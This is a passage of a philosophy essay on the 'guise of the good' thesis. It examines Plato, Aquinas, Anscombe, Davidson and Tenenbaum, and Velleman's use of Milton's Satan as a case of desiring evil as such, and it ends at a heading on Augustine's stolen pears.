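# Wanting what one sees as bad: perverse, compulsive and knowingly bad desires as counterexamples to the guise of the good

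## What the guise of the good claims and what would refute it

The guise of the good is the thesis that an agent desires, or intentionally does, only what she sees as good in some respect. Orsi's survey *The Guise of the Good* opens with a writer who goes to the medicine cabinet and puts drops in his tired eyes. Even if he has picked up the wrong bottle, or is ignoring side effects he knows about, he sees some point in what he is doing, namely resting his eyes, and an account of his action that left this out would not explain it. Defenders of the thesis hold that the same is true of desire and action in general. The medieval scholastics put the thesis as *quidquid appetitur, appetitur sub specie boni* (whatever anyone desires, she desires under the guise of the good).

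Most defenders mean this as a claim about what desire and action are, so a single clear exception would count against it. Critics have proposed many. Michael Stocker argued in 1979 that people in despair can lose all desire for what they still think good. David Velleman argued in 1992 that Milton's Satan desires evil because it is evil, and Kieran Setiya argued in 2010 that people can act on reasons they themselves think are no good. Much depends on who is right. Joseph Raz, who accepts the thesis for most actions, calls the thesis the "keystone" that joins the theory of value to the theory of rationality and the understanding of intentional action. But philosophers have meant different things by the thesis, and a case that refutes one version may not refute another.

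### From Plato to Davidson

Plato argues for the thesis in the *Meno* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924). Meno has proposed that virtue is desiring fine things and being able to get them, and Socrates answers that the first half distinguishes nobody, because everyone desires good things. Meno thinks that some people desire bad things. Socrates replies that those who mistake a bad thing for a good one desire the good, and that those who expect the bad thing to benefit them do not know that it is bad. That leaves people who know that the thing is bad and will harm them. They also know that harm makes people miserable, and nobody wishes to be miserable, so Socrates concludes that nobody desires what is bad.

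In *Plato on the Desire for the Good*, Barney considers the objection to the last step that a person can irrationally want something she knows will make her unhappy, without wanting the unhappiness. Socrates could rule this out if every desire came from one master desire for happiness, but Barney doubts that Plato thought so. She reads him as making the more modest claim that we cannot desire a thing without first finding it valuable in some way, for instance as pleasant, honourable or liberating. She adds that "evil", the word Lamb uses throughout, is a misleading translation of the Greek *kakon*, since good and bad in this argument are not moral terms.

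In the *Protagoras*, Socrates simply asserts that no one willingly goes toward what he believes to be bad, and the usually quarrelsome sophists around him agree. Plato sometimes makes a stranger claim, that people desire only what really is good. Barney illustrates the difference with Archelaus, a murderous tyrant who says he wants power. If people desire what appears good to them, Archelaus wants power because he thinks it good. But if they desire only what really is good, and power without wisdom is not, then he does not want power, even though he says he does. Later philosophers took up the claim about the apparent good, which is the subject of the modern debate.

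Aquinas, in *The Objects of the Will*, a question of his *Summa Theologiae*, grounds the thesis in a general theory of appetite. An appetite is an inclination, and a thing inclines only toward what resembles and suits it. Since everything is good insofar as it exists, every inclination is toward a good. Things without awareness incline by nature toward what is really good, but a person inclines toward what she apprehends, so she can will something that is not really good, provided she apprehends it as good. Bad things also concern the will, but as things to avoid. Willows (2022), in *Good, Actually*, points out that Aristotle and Aquinas applied the principle even to plants, planets and bodily organs, and argues that modern philosophers have made the thesis easier to attack by keeping the psychology and dropping the metaphysics. He may be right, but anyone who doesn't accept the metaphysics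 needs another reason to believe the psychology.

Thomas Hobbes kept the words of the thesis but reversed the order of explanation. He wrote that a man calls good whatever he desires, and on this view "good" is only a name for what the speaker happens to desire. As Barney explains, Plato holds that we desire things because we already find them good, while Hobbes holds that we desire them first and then call them good. Hobbes's version makes it trivially true that everyone desires what he calls good, so only Plato's version gives critics something to refute.

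Kant calls the thesis an "old formula of the Schools": we desire nothing except under the guise of the good, and shun nothing except under the guise of the bad. His own restatement covers only what we will "under the direction of reason". Orsi's *The modern guise of the good* sets out two readings of that qualification. Robert Louden takes it to mean that people do not always act under the guise of the good. Sergio Tenenbaum, the thesis's most thorough recent defender, replies that someone who makes self-love her principle still represents her actions as good. After Kant, the thesis received relatively little attention until Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957). Donald Davidson held that a person who acts for a reason sees something to be said for the action. Scholars dispute whether Anscombe accepted the thesis in its now usual form, but her examples supply its best-known argument.

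### Versions of the thesis

Versions of the thesis differ in what they cover. Tenenbaum applies it to both desires and intentions. Jennifer Hawkins defends it only for desires, and Raz chiefly for intentions. Others apply it to acting for a reason, which may leave out things a person does, in Anscombe's phrase, for no particular reason. Which examples count against the thesis depends on its scope. Gary Watson describes a squash player who, during a humiliating defeat, feels an urge to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. If he sees nothing good in doing so and restrains himself, his urge is a problem for the thesis about desires but not for Raz's version.

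Versions of the guise of the good also differ on what it is to see something as good. On the judgment version, it is to believe or judge that the thing is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) gives the simplest form, that to desire something is to believe it good. On Raz's more careful version, the belief belongs to the intention, as a belief that something is dangerous belongs to fear, and the agent need not have it in mind when she acts. Even so, the squash player does not believe there is any value in breaking a man's nose. Small children and animals also want things, and it is doubtful that they have beliefs about value.

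Defenders of the appearance version answer these cases by comparing desire to perception. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has measured them. Similarly, hitting the opponent can still seem good to the player while he judges it worthless. The appearance version still needs an account of how anything can seem good to a creature that lacks the concept of good. In the handbook chapter *The Guise of the Good*, Tenenbaum suggests that "good" need not be part of a desire's content. Someone who believes that it is raining already takes this to be true, without any further thought about truth, and desiring something may likewise be a way of taking it to be good. Hawkins instead credits infants with "evaluative impressions", experiences in which, for example, grabbing an object feels to them like the thing to do.

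If having a desire were the only evidence that its object seems good to the agent, no desire could count as evidence against the appearance version, which would then be as empty as Hobbes's. Defenders of the appearance version therefore need other evidence that the object seems good, such as what the agent says in favour of it, what she notices about it, or whether she is pleased to get it.

On the correctness version, a desire is correct only if its object is good, whatever the agent thinks of that object. The model is again belief, since a false belief is defective even if the believer never finds out. Philosophers often call truth the constitutive aim of belief, meaning an aim that an attitude must have to be a belief at all. Tenenbaum gives goodness a similar place in action, but he also claims that the agent takes what she does to be good. Someone could accept the standard and reject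 that further claim. A person who wants something she thinks wholly worthless is then no counterexample, since her desire can be both real and mistaken. A critic of the correctness version has to show that there need be nothing wrong with a desire for the worthless, which is harder to show by describing a case.

Nearly all defenders of the guise of the good claim only that an agent must see what she wants as good in some respect. Davidson proposed a much stronger principle, quoted in Tenenbaum's encyclopedia entry *Guise of the Good* (2013): if an agent judges it better to do *x* than *y*, she wants to do *x* more than she wants to do *y*. If the converse also holds, the strength of a desire matches the value the agent sees in its object. This seems to have many everyday exceptions. Tenenbaum mentions someone who thinks a gift to Oxfam exactly as good as a gift to the American Heart Association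 but still prefers to give to the heart charity. Her preference is consistent with the weaker thesis, because she sees good in both gifts.

"Good" here stands for a family of more specific ideas (the agreeable, the useful, the beautiful, the honourable, the lesser evil) and does not have to mean moral good. Some philosophers would replace it with the idea of a normative reason, a consideration that really counts in favour of an act. On this variant, the agent sees what she does as supported by reasons. Alex Gregory defends it under the name "the guise of reasons".

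Velleman and Peter Railton have pressed a dilemma against this broad notion of the good. If "good" means something definite, such as pleasure or knowledge, the thesis is false, since people plainly pursue other things. If it means whatever people pursue, the thesis is true but uninformative. Philip Clark and Tenenbaum both look for an account on which "good" names no particular goal but still has a meaning of its own. Anscombe sets a similar limit on what an agent can count as good. Bond's *On Desiring the Desirable* discusses a passage in which she allows that the agent may be wrong in thinking that the object has a certain good feature, but insists that the feature "must really be one of the many forms of good". A man can explain why he wants a tonic by saying that it will make him healthy, even if he is mistaken, but not just by saying that it contains an even number of molecules.

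### The argument from intelligibility

Anscombe distinguishes intentional actions as those to which the question "Why?" applies, in the sense that asks for the agent's reason. Tenenbaum gives the example of a man pumping water. If he says he is pumping so that the water will run another mile south, we naturally ask why he wants that. If he says it will reach children who otherwise have no clean water, we stop asking. Anscombe calls such an answer a desirability characterisation, a description that shows what the agent sees in the thing he wants.

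Some people can give no such answer about what they want. Anscombe imagines a man who announces that he wants a saucer of mud. Asked what for, he says that he doesn't want it for anything, he just wants it. His listener would try to find out in what way the mud seems desirable to him. If the man replies that philosophers have shown that anything can be an object of desire, and that this happens to be his, Anscombe calls the reply "fair nonsense". The difficulty is that he hasn't made the want intelligible, not that it is foolish. Willows contrasts him with a man about to sell his last cow for a handful of beans. This man might say that he likes beans, that the beans are magic, or that the trader has threatened to beat him. These may be poor reasons, but each makes sense of the sale. If he says that he hates beans and will be worse off, he has given no reason at all, and we begin to wonder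 whether he is hypnotised or delirious.

Tenenbaum points out that the saucer of mud is a weak example, because people want to do things or want things to be so, and a saucer of mud is neither an act nor a state of affairs. We cannot believe a saucer of mud either, but nothing follows from that about the nature of belief. The problem is specific to this example. Anscombe also describes someone who hunts out all the green books in his house, spreads them carefully on the roof and, when asked why, says he just thought he would. Spreading books on a roof is grammatically a proper object of desire, but his answer is still baffling.

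The defender argues from such cases in two steps. An intentional action must make sense to the person who does it, and it makes sense to her only if she sees some good in it. The examples support the first step fairly well. They give less support to the second, because the agent in each case sees nothing good or bad in the act, which leaves open whether seeing something bad in it could make it intelligible to her just as well. Setiya disputes the second step, arguing that an agent must know her reason for acting but can know it without thinking it a good one. A stubborn critic can also deny the first step and call the man with the books odd but possible. Tenenbaum concedes that the saucer of mud and similar examples do not settle the issue, and he suspects that neither side's examples will without arguments of principle.

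### Weakness of will

Most people's first example is akrasia, or weakness of will, which is intentionally doing what one judges worse than an available alternative. A smoker, for instance, lights a cigarette even though she is convinced that she would do better to refuse it. She judges smoking worse than abstaining, but she can still think that the cigarette will be pleasant or will calm her down. The thesis requires only that she see some good in smoking, so she can act against her judgment and still satisfy it.

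The akratic smoker is a serious problem for Davidson's stronger principle, which ties what a person wants more to what she judges better, as he recognized. He responds by distinguishing two judgments. Her all-things-considered judgment is conditional, holding that abstaining is best given all the relevant considerations. Her all-out judgment is the unconditional one that smoking is best, and Davidson identifies it with her intention to smoke. The two judgments do not contradict each other, so she can make both. She is still irrational, because her all-out judgment ought to follow her all-things-considered one, and this fits our ordinary view of akrasia as irrational.

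Several philosophers have objected that akratic people often act against their all-out judgment too. The smoker may think, without qualification, that she should not be doing this. Tenenbaum therefore gives up the idea that she must judge smoking to be *better*. On his account, smoking appears good to her, and although she has already discounted that appearance, she moves from it to treating smoking as good, much as a person can keep drawing a conclusion from evidence she knows to be unsound. Treating smoking as good in this sense is not a belief, so she can still believe that abstaining is best.

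Orsi's survey describes a harder case, a smoker who judges everything about smoking bad, including the pleasure and the relief. This is a serious problem for the judgment version. Its defender must say either that she does believe something about the cigarette is good, whatever she tells us, or that she is not smoking intentionally, and neither is easy to believe of someone who has walked to the shop for a packet. The appearance version can allow that the relief still seems good to her even though she judges it bad. So an akratic action is a counterexample only if the agent sees no good at all in it, and it is one for that reason rather than because she is weak-willed.

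### The converse thesis and motivational internalism

The converse of the thesis is that an agent desires whatever she sees as good. Some philosophers accept both claims. If desires are appearances of the good, as Tenenbaum and Graham Oddie hold, then an agent desires something whenever it appears good to her, and only then. Raz allows an evaluative belief to exist without any intention, and one can consistently accept the thesis and reject its converse. Stocker's cases bear mainly on the converse, because they involve people who still judge things good but have stopped wanting them.

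Motivational internalism is the view that sincerely judging an act morally right or good brings some motivation to do it. The usual counterexample is the amoralist, who knows what morality requires but isn't motivated by it. If a swindler sincerely agrees that fraud is wrong but has no motivation at all to be honest, internalism is false.

The swindler does not refute the guise of the good. That thesis is about what he wants, and he wants money, which he sees as good. He does not refute the converse, that we want whatever we see as good, either. As Tenenbaum points out in his encyclopedia entry, judging something morally good is not the same as judging it good. The swindler may think of morality as a code that other people care about and see nothing in honesty that makes it worth having. If he did see honesty as good and still had no desire for it, he would be evidence against the converse,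 but so would anyone who saw music or friendship as good and had no desire for it, so the objection would not depend on his indifference to morality in particular.

### What a counterexample needs

A case refutes the guise of the good if the agent has a real desire or acts intentionally, does not see the object of that desire or act as good in any respect, and has no hidden further end. Defenders challenge proposed counterexamples on each of these grounds.

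The first is harder to apply than it looks, because philosophers disagree about what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes will bring it about. This definition does not mention goodness, so if it is right, counterexamples should be easy to find. But it seems to count too much as desire. Dennis Stampe describes a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault, and who becomes disposed to serve that way out of nerves, though he does not want to double-fault. A defender can therefore ask whether a strange urge is a desire or only something that happens to the person. Orsi calls this kind of reply "exclusion". To avoid assuming what she set out to prove, the defender must distinguish the two without relying on whether the agent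 sees any good in the thing.

Under the second condition, any good counts, even a small one such as relief from tension, a moment's amusement or the avoidance of something worse. What "seeing no good" means depends on the version of the claim. For the judgment version, the agent need only believe that there is nothing good in the thing, while for the appearance version it must not even seem good to her, and she is not always the best judge of that. A defender who finds some good in what the agent wants is making the reply that Orsi calls "inclusion".

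The third condition concerns people who want a thing for the sake of something else. A patient may see nothing good in swallowing a foul medicine in itself, but want to swallow it because she wants to be well. Someone who seems to desire the bad may likewise be attracted by a further end, such as defiance or the admiration of friends. We can find such an end by repeating Anscombe's question until the agent has no further answer. The defender needs some evidence of the end in what the agent says, does or enjoys, because if she could posit one merely to save the thesis, she could save it from any case.

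A case that meets all three conditions refutes the thesis as a universal claim. Some philosophers have considered a looser claim, that people act under the guise of the good in the way that birds lay eggs, which is true of birds in general although many individual birds never do. No single example could refute that claim. But biology can identify what is wrong with a sterile gull, and anyone who takes the looser view must also explain what has gone wrong in a person who wants what she sees as bad.

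## Milton's Satan and the desire for evil as evil

The best-known candidate for an agent who wants the bad as such is Satan in Milton's *Paradise Lost* (1667). Satan rebels against God, loses a war in Heaven and falls into Hell. At the start of Book IV he comes down to Earth, "inflam'd with rage", to avenge his defeat on Adam and Eve, who have done him no harm. He considers repenting but decides against it, because he thinks that if he won back his old place he would soon retract whatever he had promised in pain, and that God knows this too well to offer peace. So he says farewell to hope, fear and remorse, and declares: "all good to me is lost; Evil, be thou my good."

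If Satan now wants evil because it is evil, and sees no good in it, he is a counterexample to the guise of the good. He can be one even though he is fictional, because most defenders make a claim about what desire is, and an imagined agent counts against such a claim as long as he is possible. Velleman, who made Satan central to the debate in his 1992 paper *The Guise of the Good*, says he is committed only to the claim that the concept of desire allows for wanting the bad as such, even if some fact of human psychology prevents people from doing so.

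### What Satan sees in evil

In *Intention*, Anscombe says she does not think the line is senseless. If we ask Satan what the good of evil is, he may answer that the good of it is that it's bad. We can then ask what the good of its being bad is. He might reply by condemning good as "impotent, slavish, and inglorious", and say that by making evil his good he keeps his liberty, in "the unsubmissiveness of my will". This reply gives a desirability characterisation of evil.

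Velleman calls this "a rather sappy Satan". A Satan who rejects the good because he finds it slavish and inglorious is still trying to get things right. His real goals are liberty and glory, so he remains at heart a lover of the good. According to Velleman, the true Satan wants what he correctly thinks unworthy of approval, and he would be "just another well-intentioned fool" if he came to think it really good.

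This complaint doesn't distinguish seeing something as good in some respect from seeing it as good on the whole. Anscombe's Satan can think, correctly, that ruining Adam and Eve is cruel and unjust, and still see one good thing in it, that by doing it he submits to nobody. He would be a well-intentioned fool only if he thought the ruin good on balance. His defiance consists in doing evil, since one cannot defy an authority without going against its will, so he doesn't merely put up with evil as a patient puts up with foul medicine. Someone who would destroy two innocent people to keep his own will unsubdued doesn't seem especially sappy. But he does love something he counts as good, and Velleman is asking for an agent who doesn't.

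The rest of the speech supports Anscombe. Satan goes straight on to give a further end: by evil he will hold "divided empire with Heaven's King", and perhaps come to rule more than half. He introduces this with "at least", as someone consoling himself would. When he says that all good is lost *to him*, he is complaining that he cannot have it, not that it is worthless. In Book I he has already told a fellow rebel that doing ill will be "our sole delight" because it is "the contrary to his [God's] high will". Some evidence against this reading comes from earlier in the Book IV speech, where he admits that his crown has made him supreme only in misery and is bitter about the joy ambition brings. So he doesn't expect to enjoy his empire, but people often want power or revenge without expecting to enjoy it.

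Oderberg (2015), in *All for the Good*, draws a similar conclusion from the wording of the line, noting that Satan does not say "Evil, be thou my intent". To avoid making Satan contradict himself, Oderberg takes him to be asking evil to offer him something good, such as power, pleasure or the satisfaction of disobeying his creator. Oderberg thinks Anscombe had the matter "completely right". But Velleman can avoid the contradiction too, because on his reading Satan makes evil his good simply by resolving to desire and pursue it, without changing his opinion of its value. The wording fits either reading, so the lines about empire are better evidence.

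Satan's earlier history may also support Anscombe. He rebels after God presents his Son to the angels and commands them all to acknowledge the Son's authority, which Satan takes as a demotion. In *Why philosophers should read Paradise Lost*, Mulgan (2026) argues that a perfect rational creature would never willingly disobey a command it believed legitimate, so Satan must first have refused to believe that God had the authority to give it. His rebellion would then begin with a failure of belief rather than a love of evil. Mulgan offers this as a philosophically interesting interpretation and doesn't defend it as a reading of Milton's text. The argument also concerns the fall rather than the later speech, and Velleman would presumably reject its main premise. Mulgan also mentions the old dispute over whether Satan is a cowardly fool, as C. S. Lewis thought, or a tragic hero at war with a tyrant,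 as William Empson did. Neither character is much like Velleman's Satan, since the fool misjudges what is worth having and the hero fights for liberty.

Milton's Satan is therefore probably closer to Anscombe's than to Velleman's. This is a limited problem for Velleman, who could invent another Satan with no interest in empire or liberty. He also has a general argument that the nature of desire allows for such a Satan.

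### Two stories about action

Velleman complains that the agent in much philosophy of action is "a square", who does nothing intentionally unless he regards it as desirable. He wants a theory with room for people who are "disaffected, refractory, silly, satanic, or punk". He thinks philosophers came to picture agents this way partly by trying to combine two accounts of how actions come about, which he calls the story of motivation and the story of rational guidance.

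In the story of motivation, a desire and a belief together cause an action. A man looks at his watch because he wants to know the time and believes that looking will tell him. The content of his desire, "I know the time", does not favour looking at a watch over ignoring it, and neither does the content of his belief. If he were averse to knowing the time, the same belief would lead him to avoid looking at his watch. He looks because of his attitude to the proposition "I know the time", not because of the proposition itself.

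In the story of rational guidance, a person who acts for a reason grasps a consideration that really favours the action, and acts because of that. Velleman compares her to someone drawing a conclusion from premises, who is responding to the support they give it. The premises support the conclusion whatever attitude anyone takes to them.

The story of motivation and the story of guidance could both fit one action if each gave only part of the explanation. But philosophers have tended to treat each as complete, so they have had to revise one to match the other. On the common-sense view, a consideration moves an agent because it justifies the action. Noncognitivists revise the story of guidance by holding that the consideration justifies the action because believing it moves the agent, given what he wants. Cognitivists revise the story of motivation by making a justification part of the desire.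 Velleman takes Davidson as their leading representative.

Davidson's example is a cook who wants to improve the taste of his stew and believes that adding sage will do it. Nothing interesting follows from "I improve the taste of the stew" and "adding sage will improve the taste". Davidson therefore expresses the cook's desire as an evaluation, "it is desirable to improve the taste of the stew". Together with the belief about sage, this supports the conclusion that adding sage is desirable, so the cook can seem to be following an argument when his desire moves him. But on this account every desire involves a favourable value judgment, and everyone who acts on a desire acts under the guise of the good.

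### The objection from children and animals

Young children are a problem for Davidson. A child wants things long before she has the concept of something's being worth wanting. Velleman thinks adults have to teach her this concept, and asks how they could do so except by disciplining desires she already has. If he is right, desires come before the concept and cannot consist in judgments that use it. Tenenbaum agrees that children and animals are a particular problem for anyone who explains desire by evaluative belief, who must then deny that they have desires, or at least desires of the same kind as ours.

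Someone might reply that very young children don't act for reasons either, so we shouldn't expect their desires to contain justifications. Velleman answers that this makes the problem worse for Davidson, who treats being moved by a desire as equivalent to being guided by a reason and so can't account for a creature that is moved by desires but too young to be guided by reasons.

Davidson often puts his claim more cautiously, saying that the evaluation is the "natural expression" of the desire and not its content. Children can then have desires they can't express, but so can the cook, and he can have them without having the evaluation in mind. An evaluation he doesn't have in mind cannot guide him, yet Davidson introduced it to explain how the cook's desire guides him.

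The more sophisticated cognitivist appeals to direction of fit. A person who believes something regards it as true, while a person who desires something regards it as to be made true. Perhaps regarding a thing as good is just regarding it as to be made true. On this view goodness belongs to the attitude and not to its content, as truth does in belief. We should not analyse the belief that it is raining as the further belief that "it is raining" is true, because that belief would need the same analysis, and so on. A child could then take something to be good before she has the concept of goodness. Velleman finds a view of this kind in Dennis Stampe, and Tenenbaum favours one too.

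This answers the objection from children, and Velleman accepts this use of the word "good." But he denies that regarding a thing as good in this sense means making a value judgment about it.

### Belief, fantasy and the aim of desire

People regard many things as true without believing them. Someone who daydreams that she has won a prize, or assumes for the sake of argument that a bridge will fall, treats this as a description of how things are rather than a plan for changing them. Yet her daydream gives her no reason to spend the prize money. Velleman concludes that regarding something as true does not by itself justify anything, and that belief must have a further feature that fantasy lacks.

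Velleman distinguishes belief from assumption and fantasy by how a person regulates each attitude. She believes something when the evidence seems to support it and stops when the evidence turns against it. She keeps up an assumption as long as it helps the argument, and a fantasy as long as it excites or comforts her. A believer, or the part of her mind that forms her beliefs, aims to accept only what is really true, which Velleman calls the constitutive aim of belief. Because of this aim, one belief can support another, whereas a fantasy cannot support even another fantasy.

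People who wish or hope for something, like people who desire it, regard it as to be made true, and Velleman calls all these attitudes forms of approval. A desire could be a value judgment only if the person were trying to approve only of what really is to be brought about, and Velleman sees no sign of this. He suggests that desire differs from wishing because we desire only what seems attainable. We can wish for something impossible, but we cannot desire it, and we cannot desire what seems to have come about already. On this view, the constitutive aim of desire is therefore the attainable rather than the good. He concludes that a desire cannot justify an action from the agent's own point of view, just as a fantasy cannot justify a belief.

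Velleman illustrates this with a comparison he adapts from Anscombe. An inventory lists what is on the shelves, and a shopping list lists what to put there. But a page headed "Things to buy" might list what the household needs, or what someone dreams of buying if she wins the lottery. She has no reason to take the lottery list to the shops. Velleman thinks a desire resembles the lottery list, although he allows that having a desire often gives a person a reason to act. That reason might be the fact that she has the desire, and she may not have noticed that she has it even while it is moving her.

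### Five inches taller than I really am

Velleman tests his account on the proposition "I am five inches taller than I really am". A person can assume this, for instance to work out which shelves she could then reach, but she can't believe it, because a believer is trying to accept what is true and the wording alone shows her that this is false. If desire aimed at the good in the same way, nobody could desire a thing under the description that it is bad, because she would be trying to approve only of what deserves approval while approving of something as undeserving. Velleman, following Stocker, thinks that certain moods show that people do have such desires. In a playful mood we want things that we think have no particular value, and in a self-destructive mood we want things that we think of as harms. He concludes that desire lacks the kind of aim that belief has.

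The comparison between belief and desire is not quite exact, because a bad thing can also be good in some respect, while a false proposition cannot also be true in some respect. The counterpart of believing what one sees to be false is therefore wanting what one sees as good in *no* respect. A self-destructive person who wants to wreck her marriage sees this as a harm, but she may also see it as a release. A playful person who wants to walk home backwards probably expects it to be funny. Satan sees evil as evil and also, if Anscombe is right, as a way of being free. None of them wants something they see as wholly without good. Velleman's man in despair, who smashes crockery because doing so seems worthless from every perspective, is meant to want such a thing, and the argument depends on him more than on Satan.

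The argument also depends on the assumption that if an attitude aims at getting something right, nobody can have it toward an object she sees as failing to meet its standard. This is true of belief, but other attitudes seem different. Fear is supposed to be for dangerous things, so a woman who is terrified of a spider she knows to be harmless is making a mistake, but her knowledge does not remove the fear. A person might likewise go on desiring something she knows to be bad, even if desires are supposed to be for good things.

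Velleman could reply that perverse desire is stranger than a phobia. The woman fears the spider *although* she thinks it harmless, and nobody fears a thing *because* it is harmless, but Satan is supposed to want evil because it is evil. The comparison with fear explains how someone could want a thing in spite of its badness, but not how its badness could attract them. Anscombe explains the attraction, since on her reading Satan sees his freedom in the fact that what he does is evil.

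### Does desire aim at the attainable?

Velleman calls his account of the aim of desire "only an hypothesis", and claims it is more plausible than the alternative. It fits some facts about how we talk, since people say they wish they had been born in another century but rarely say they want to have been. Other cases are less clear. A widow may say she wants her husband back, knowing this is impossible, and it seems arbitrary to insist that she only wishes it.

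Even if we desire only what seems attainable, it does not follow that desire *aims* at the attainable. People can bet only on outcomes they are unsure of, but uncertainty is a condition of betting, not its aim. Attainability may be a condition of desire in the same way. Velleman himself says that a constitutive aim is necessary but not sufficient for an attitude to be a desire. That leaves room for other conditions, so desires could aim at the good and still be limited to what seems attainable.

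Velleman answers that there are no comparable grounds for linking desire with the good, and that only "allegiance to the cognitivist program" would tempt anyone to do so. But there are some grounds. Someone who wants a particular used car usually stops wanting it when she learns that the engine is ruined and that the car has nothing else to recommend it. Velleman uses the same kind of evidence, a pattern in how people take up an attitude and give it up, to show that belief aims at truth. The pattern is looser for desire, since a craving for cigarettes can survive any amount of bad news about them. He could also say that most people correct their desires because they care about wanting worthwhile things, and not because of what desire is. That would explain the car example as well as the cognitivist does. The evidence supports some connection between desire and the good, but does not show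 that the connection is part of the nature of desire.

### The good as the formal end

Tenenbaum thinks that the good is to action what truth is to belief. Truth is the *formal object* of belief, because a person takes whatever she believes to be true. It is also the *formal aim* of belief, because a belief is correct only if it is true. Similarly, whoever acts intentionally takes what she is doing to be good, and she succeeds by the internal standard of action only if it really is good. The word "formal" indicates that the good is not one of our goals alongside wealth and health, just as truth is not one of the things we believe in. The view is attractive because it gives a single account of thinking and acting, on which the two differ only in their formal aims. Tenenbaum acknowledges that anyone who rejects this picture of belief loses an important motivation for the guise of the good.

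If Tenenbaum is right, Velleman has compared the wrong things. Tenenbaum compares belief to intention, in which a person has made up her mind, and desire to perceptual appearance, which she may reject. Evil can therefore appear good to Satan while he judges it to be bad. We should then expect no desire to be as impossible as believing that one is taller than one really is.

But Satan does more than desire evil. He settles on it and carries out his plan, so on this scheme we should compare him with someone who believes a thing while seeing that it is false. Tenenbaum (2018), in *The Guise of the Guise of the Bad*, argues that such actions are a difficulty only for philosophers who put the goodness into the content of the agent's attitudes, and he explains perverse action by analogy with akrasia and perversion in belief. A nervous passenger may judge that the evidence shows flying to be safe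 and still believe that her plane will crash. A conspiracy theorist may believe a story all the more firmly because every expert rejects it. These are real but badly flawed beliefs, and they make belief look less orderly than Velleman's example suggests. Still, neither person believes something that she herself takes to be false. The conspiracy theorist treats the experts' rejection as a sign that the story is true, much as Anscombe's Satan treats the badness of an act as a sign that he is free.

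Tenenbaum also doubts that Satan wants the bad as such. Foul food, badly played music and boring activities are all bad, but they do not seem to attract Satan. If badness itself attracted him, they should attract him at least a little. This argument is not conclusive, since people who want things because they are good are not drawn to every good thing either. But it suggests that Satan is attracted specifically to moral evil, or disobedience, and he can want something he regards as morally evil while seeing a different sort of good in it. To refute the guise of the good, he would have to want something he sees as bad in every way.

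In the 1992 paper, Velleman says that people who act for reasons must care about doing what makes sense, which they can do without caring about the good. In later work he proposes that action aims at self-understanding. Tenenbaum replies that a constitutive aim must be a standard that an action can fall short of. If someone gave up a little self-understanding for a lot of money, it is hard to see why she would be failing as an agent. The good does not raise the same problem, because if the money is worth more than what she loses, taking it is the better thing to do.

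### Goodness as a standard of correctness

Amir Saemi, in *Aiming at the Good* (2015), defends a correctness version of the thesis, on which desires are subject to a standard of goodness but an agent need not think that her desire meets it. Children and animals can therefore have such desires although they lack evaluative concepts, and an adult can pursue what she knows to be bad. Similarly, many philosophers hold that an assertion is correct only if it is true. A liar who asserts what she believes to be false still makes an assertion, which is subject to the standard she means to violate. Satan's desire for evil could likewise be a real but incorrect desire, even if he knows that it is incorrect.

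Velleman already accepts something close to this. He grants that when we desire a thing, we have an attitude toward it that would be fitting if it were good. But he regards this as an external fact about the desire, of which the person may be unaware. In his view, a person can have this attitude without judging anything about value, just as she can treat someone like dirt without judging anything about soil. This is a fair point against Davidson, who needed a judgment that could guide the agent, but not against the correctness version, which does not require the agent to make any such judgment.

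Philosophers still dispute whether goodness is desire's own standard or one that we apply to it from outside. Velleman allows that a belief's aim may belong to the believer's mental faculties and not to the believer, and that evolution may have designed those faculties to track the truth. A defender of the correctness version could try to say the same about desires, but evolution would presumably have designed them to promote survival and reproduction, which is not what defenders mean by the good. Aristotelians have a different answer, which Tenenbaum illustrates with a cat hunting a mouse. Hunting is good for a cat because cats hunt by nature, and the cat does not need to know this. Humans, unlike cats, can represent their own good and act on what they take it to be. Anyone who accepts that living things have such natural ends has a reason to think that desires have a standard of their own.

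Satan is not a counterexample to the correctness version, because that version implies nothing about what he sees in evil. A philosopher who retreats to it therefore concedes Velleman's main point, that someone can want what he correctly thinks unworthy of being wanted.

### Is the thesis trivial?

A critic may suspect that defenders of the guise of the good would not accept any version of Satan as a counterexample. If he mentions liberty, they say he loves liberty. If he says he cares nothing for liberty, they suggest he wants pleasure or power, and if he denies every suggestion, they conclude he is mad.

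Oderberg comes close to accepting this. He thinks that arguing over counterexamples can only end in stalemate, and he bases the thesis on the old doctrine that evil is a privation, the absence of a good that a thing ought to have, as sickness is the absence of normal functioning. Just as nobody can intend to make a hole without intending to alter the material around it, nobody can intend an evil without intending to produce something positive on which the evil depends, and Oderberg holds that everything positive is in some respect good. He adapts an example from Aquinas, in which a builder who has a plumb line and instructions to build a vertical wall builds it at an angle. Oderberg says that if we rule out accident, incompetence and a change of plan, we have to suppose that the builder was after something else he thought good, perhaps the pleasure of disobeying or an early finish. In the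 same way, he thinks a sadistic tyrant is after pleasure, while a cold-blooded one must believe, however wildly, that the suffering he causes serves some greater objective or something similar, because otherwise he would not count as even minimally rational.

If everything positive is good, then there is some good in whatever an evildoer intends, but he may not see it or care about it. Oderberg adds that the agent must see what he is after as good in some respect. But this is the claim in dispute, and we cannot learn what a tyrant has in mind from a theory of what evil is. Oderberg would also class a cold-blooded tyrant who saw no good at all in what he was doing as insane, which leaves no possible evidence against the thesis. The thesis might still be true if the metaphysics behind it is true, but then Satan provides no support for it, and someone who doubts the metaphysics has no reason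 to accept the diagnosis.

Anscombe's reading is less open to the charge of triviality, because she names a particular good and we can say what would count against her. If Satan wants an unsubmissive will, evil should lose its appeal for him if God commanded it, and he should have little interest in wrongs that defy nobody. If he wants evil simply because it is evil, it shouldn't matter to him whether God commands it or whether it defies anyone. What he says in Book I about acting contrary to God's will is evidence for Anscombe, and so is his lack of interest in bad food and bad music. So the claim that Milton's Satan sees some good in evil is not trivial, and it is probably true. It would become trivial if a defender still made it about a Satan who wanted evil just as much when God commanded it, and who showed no sign of enjoying it or gaining from it.

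## Augustine's stolen pears and wrongdoing for its own sake

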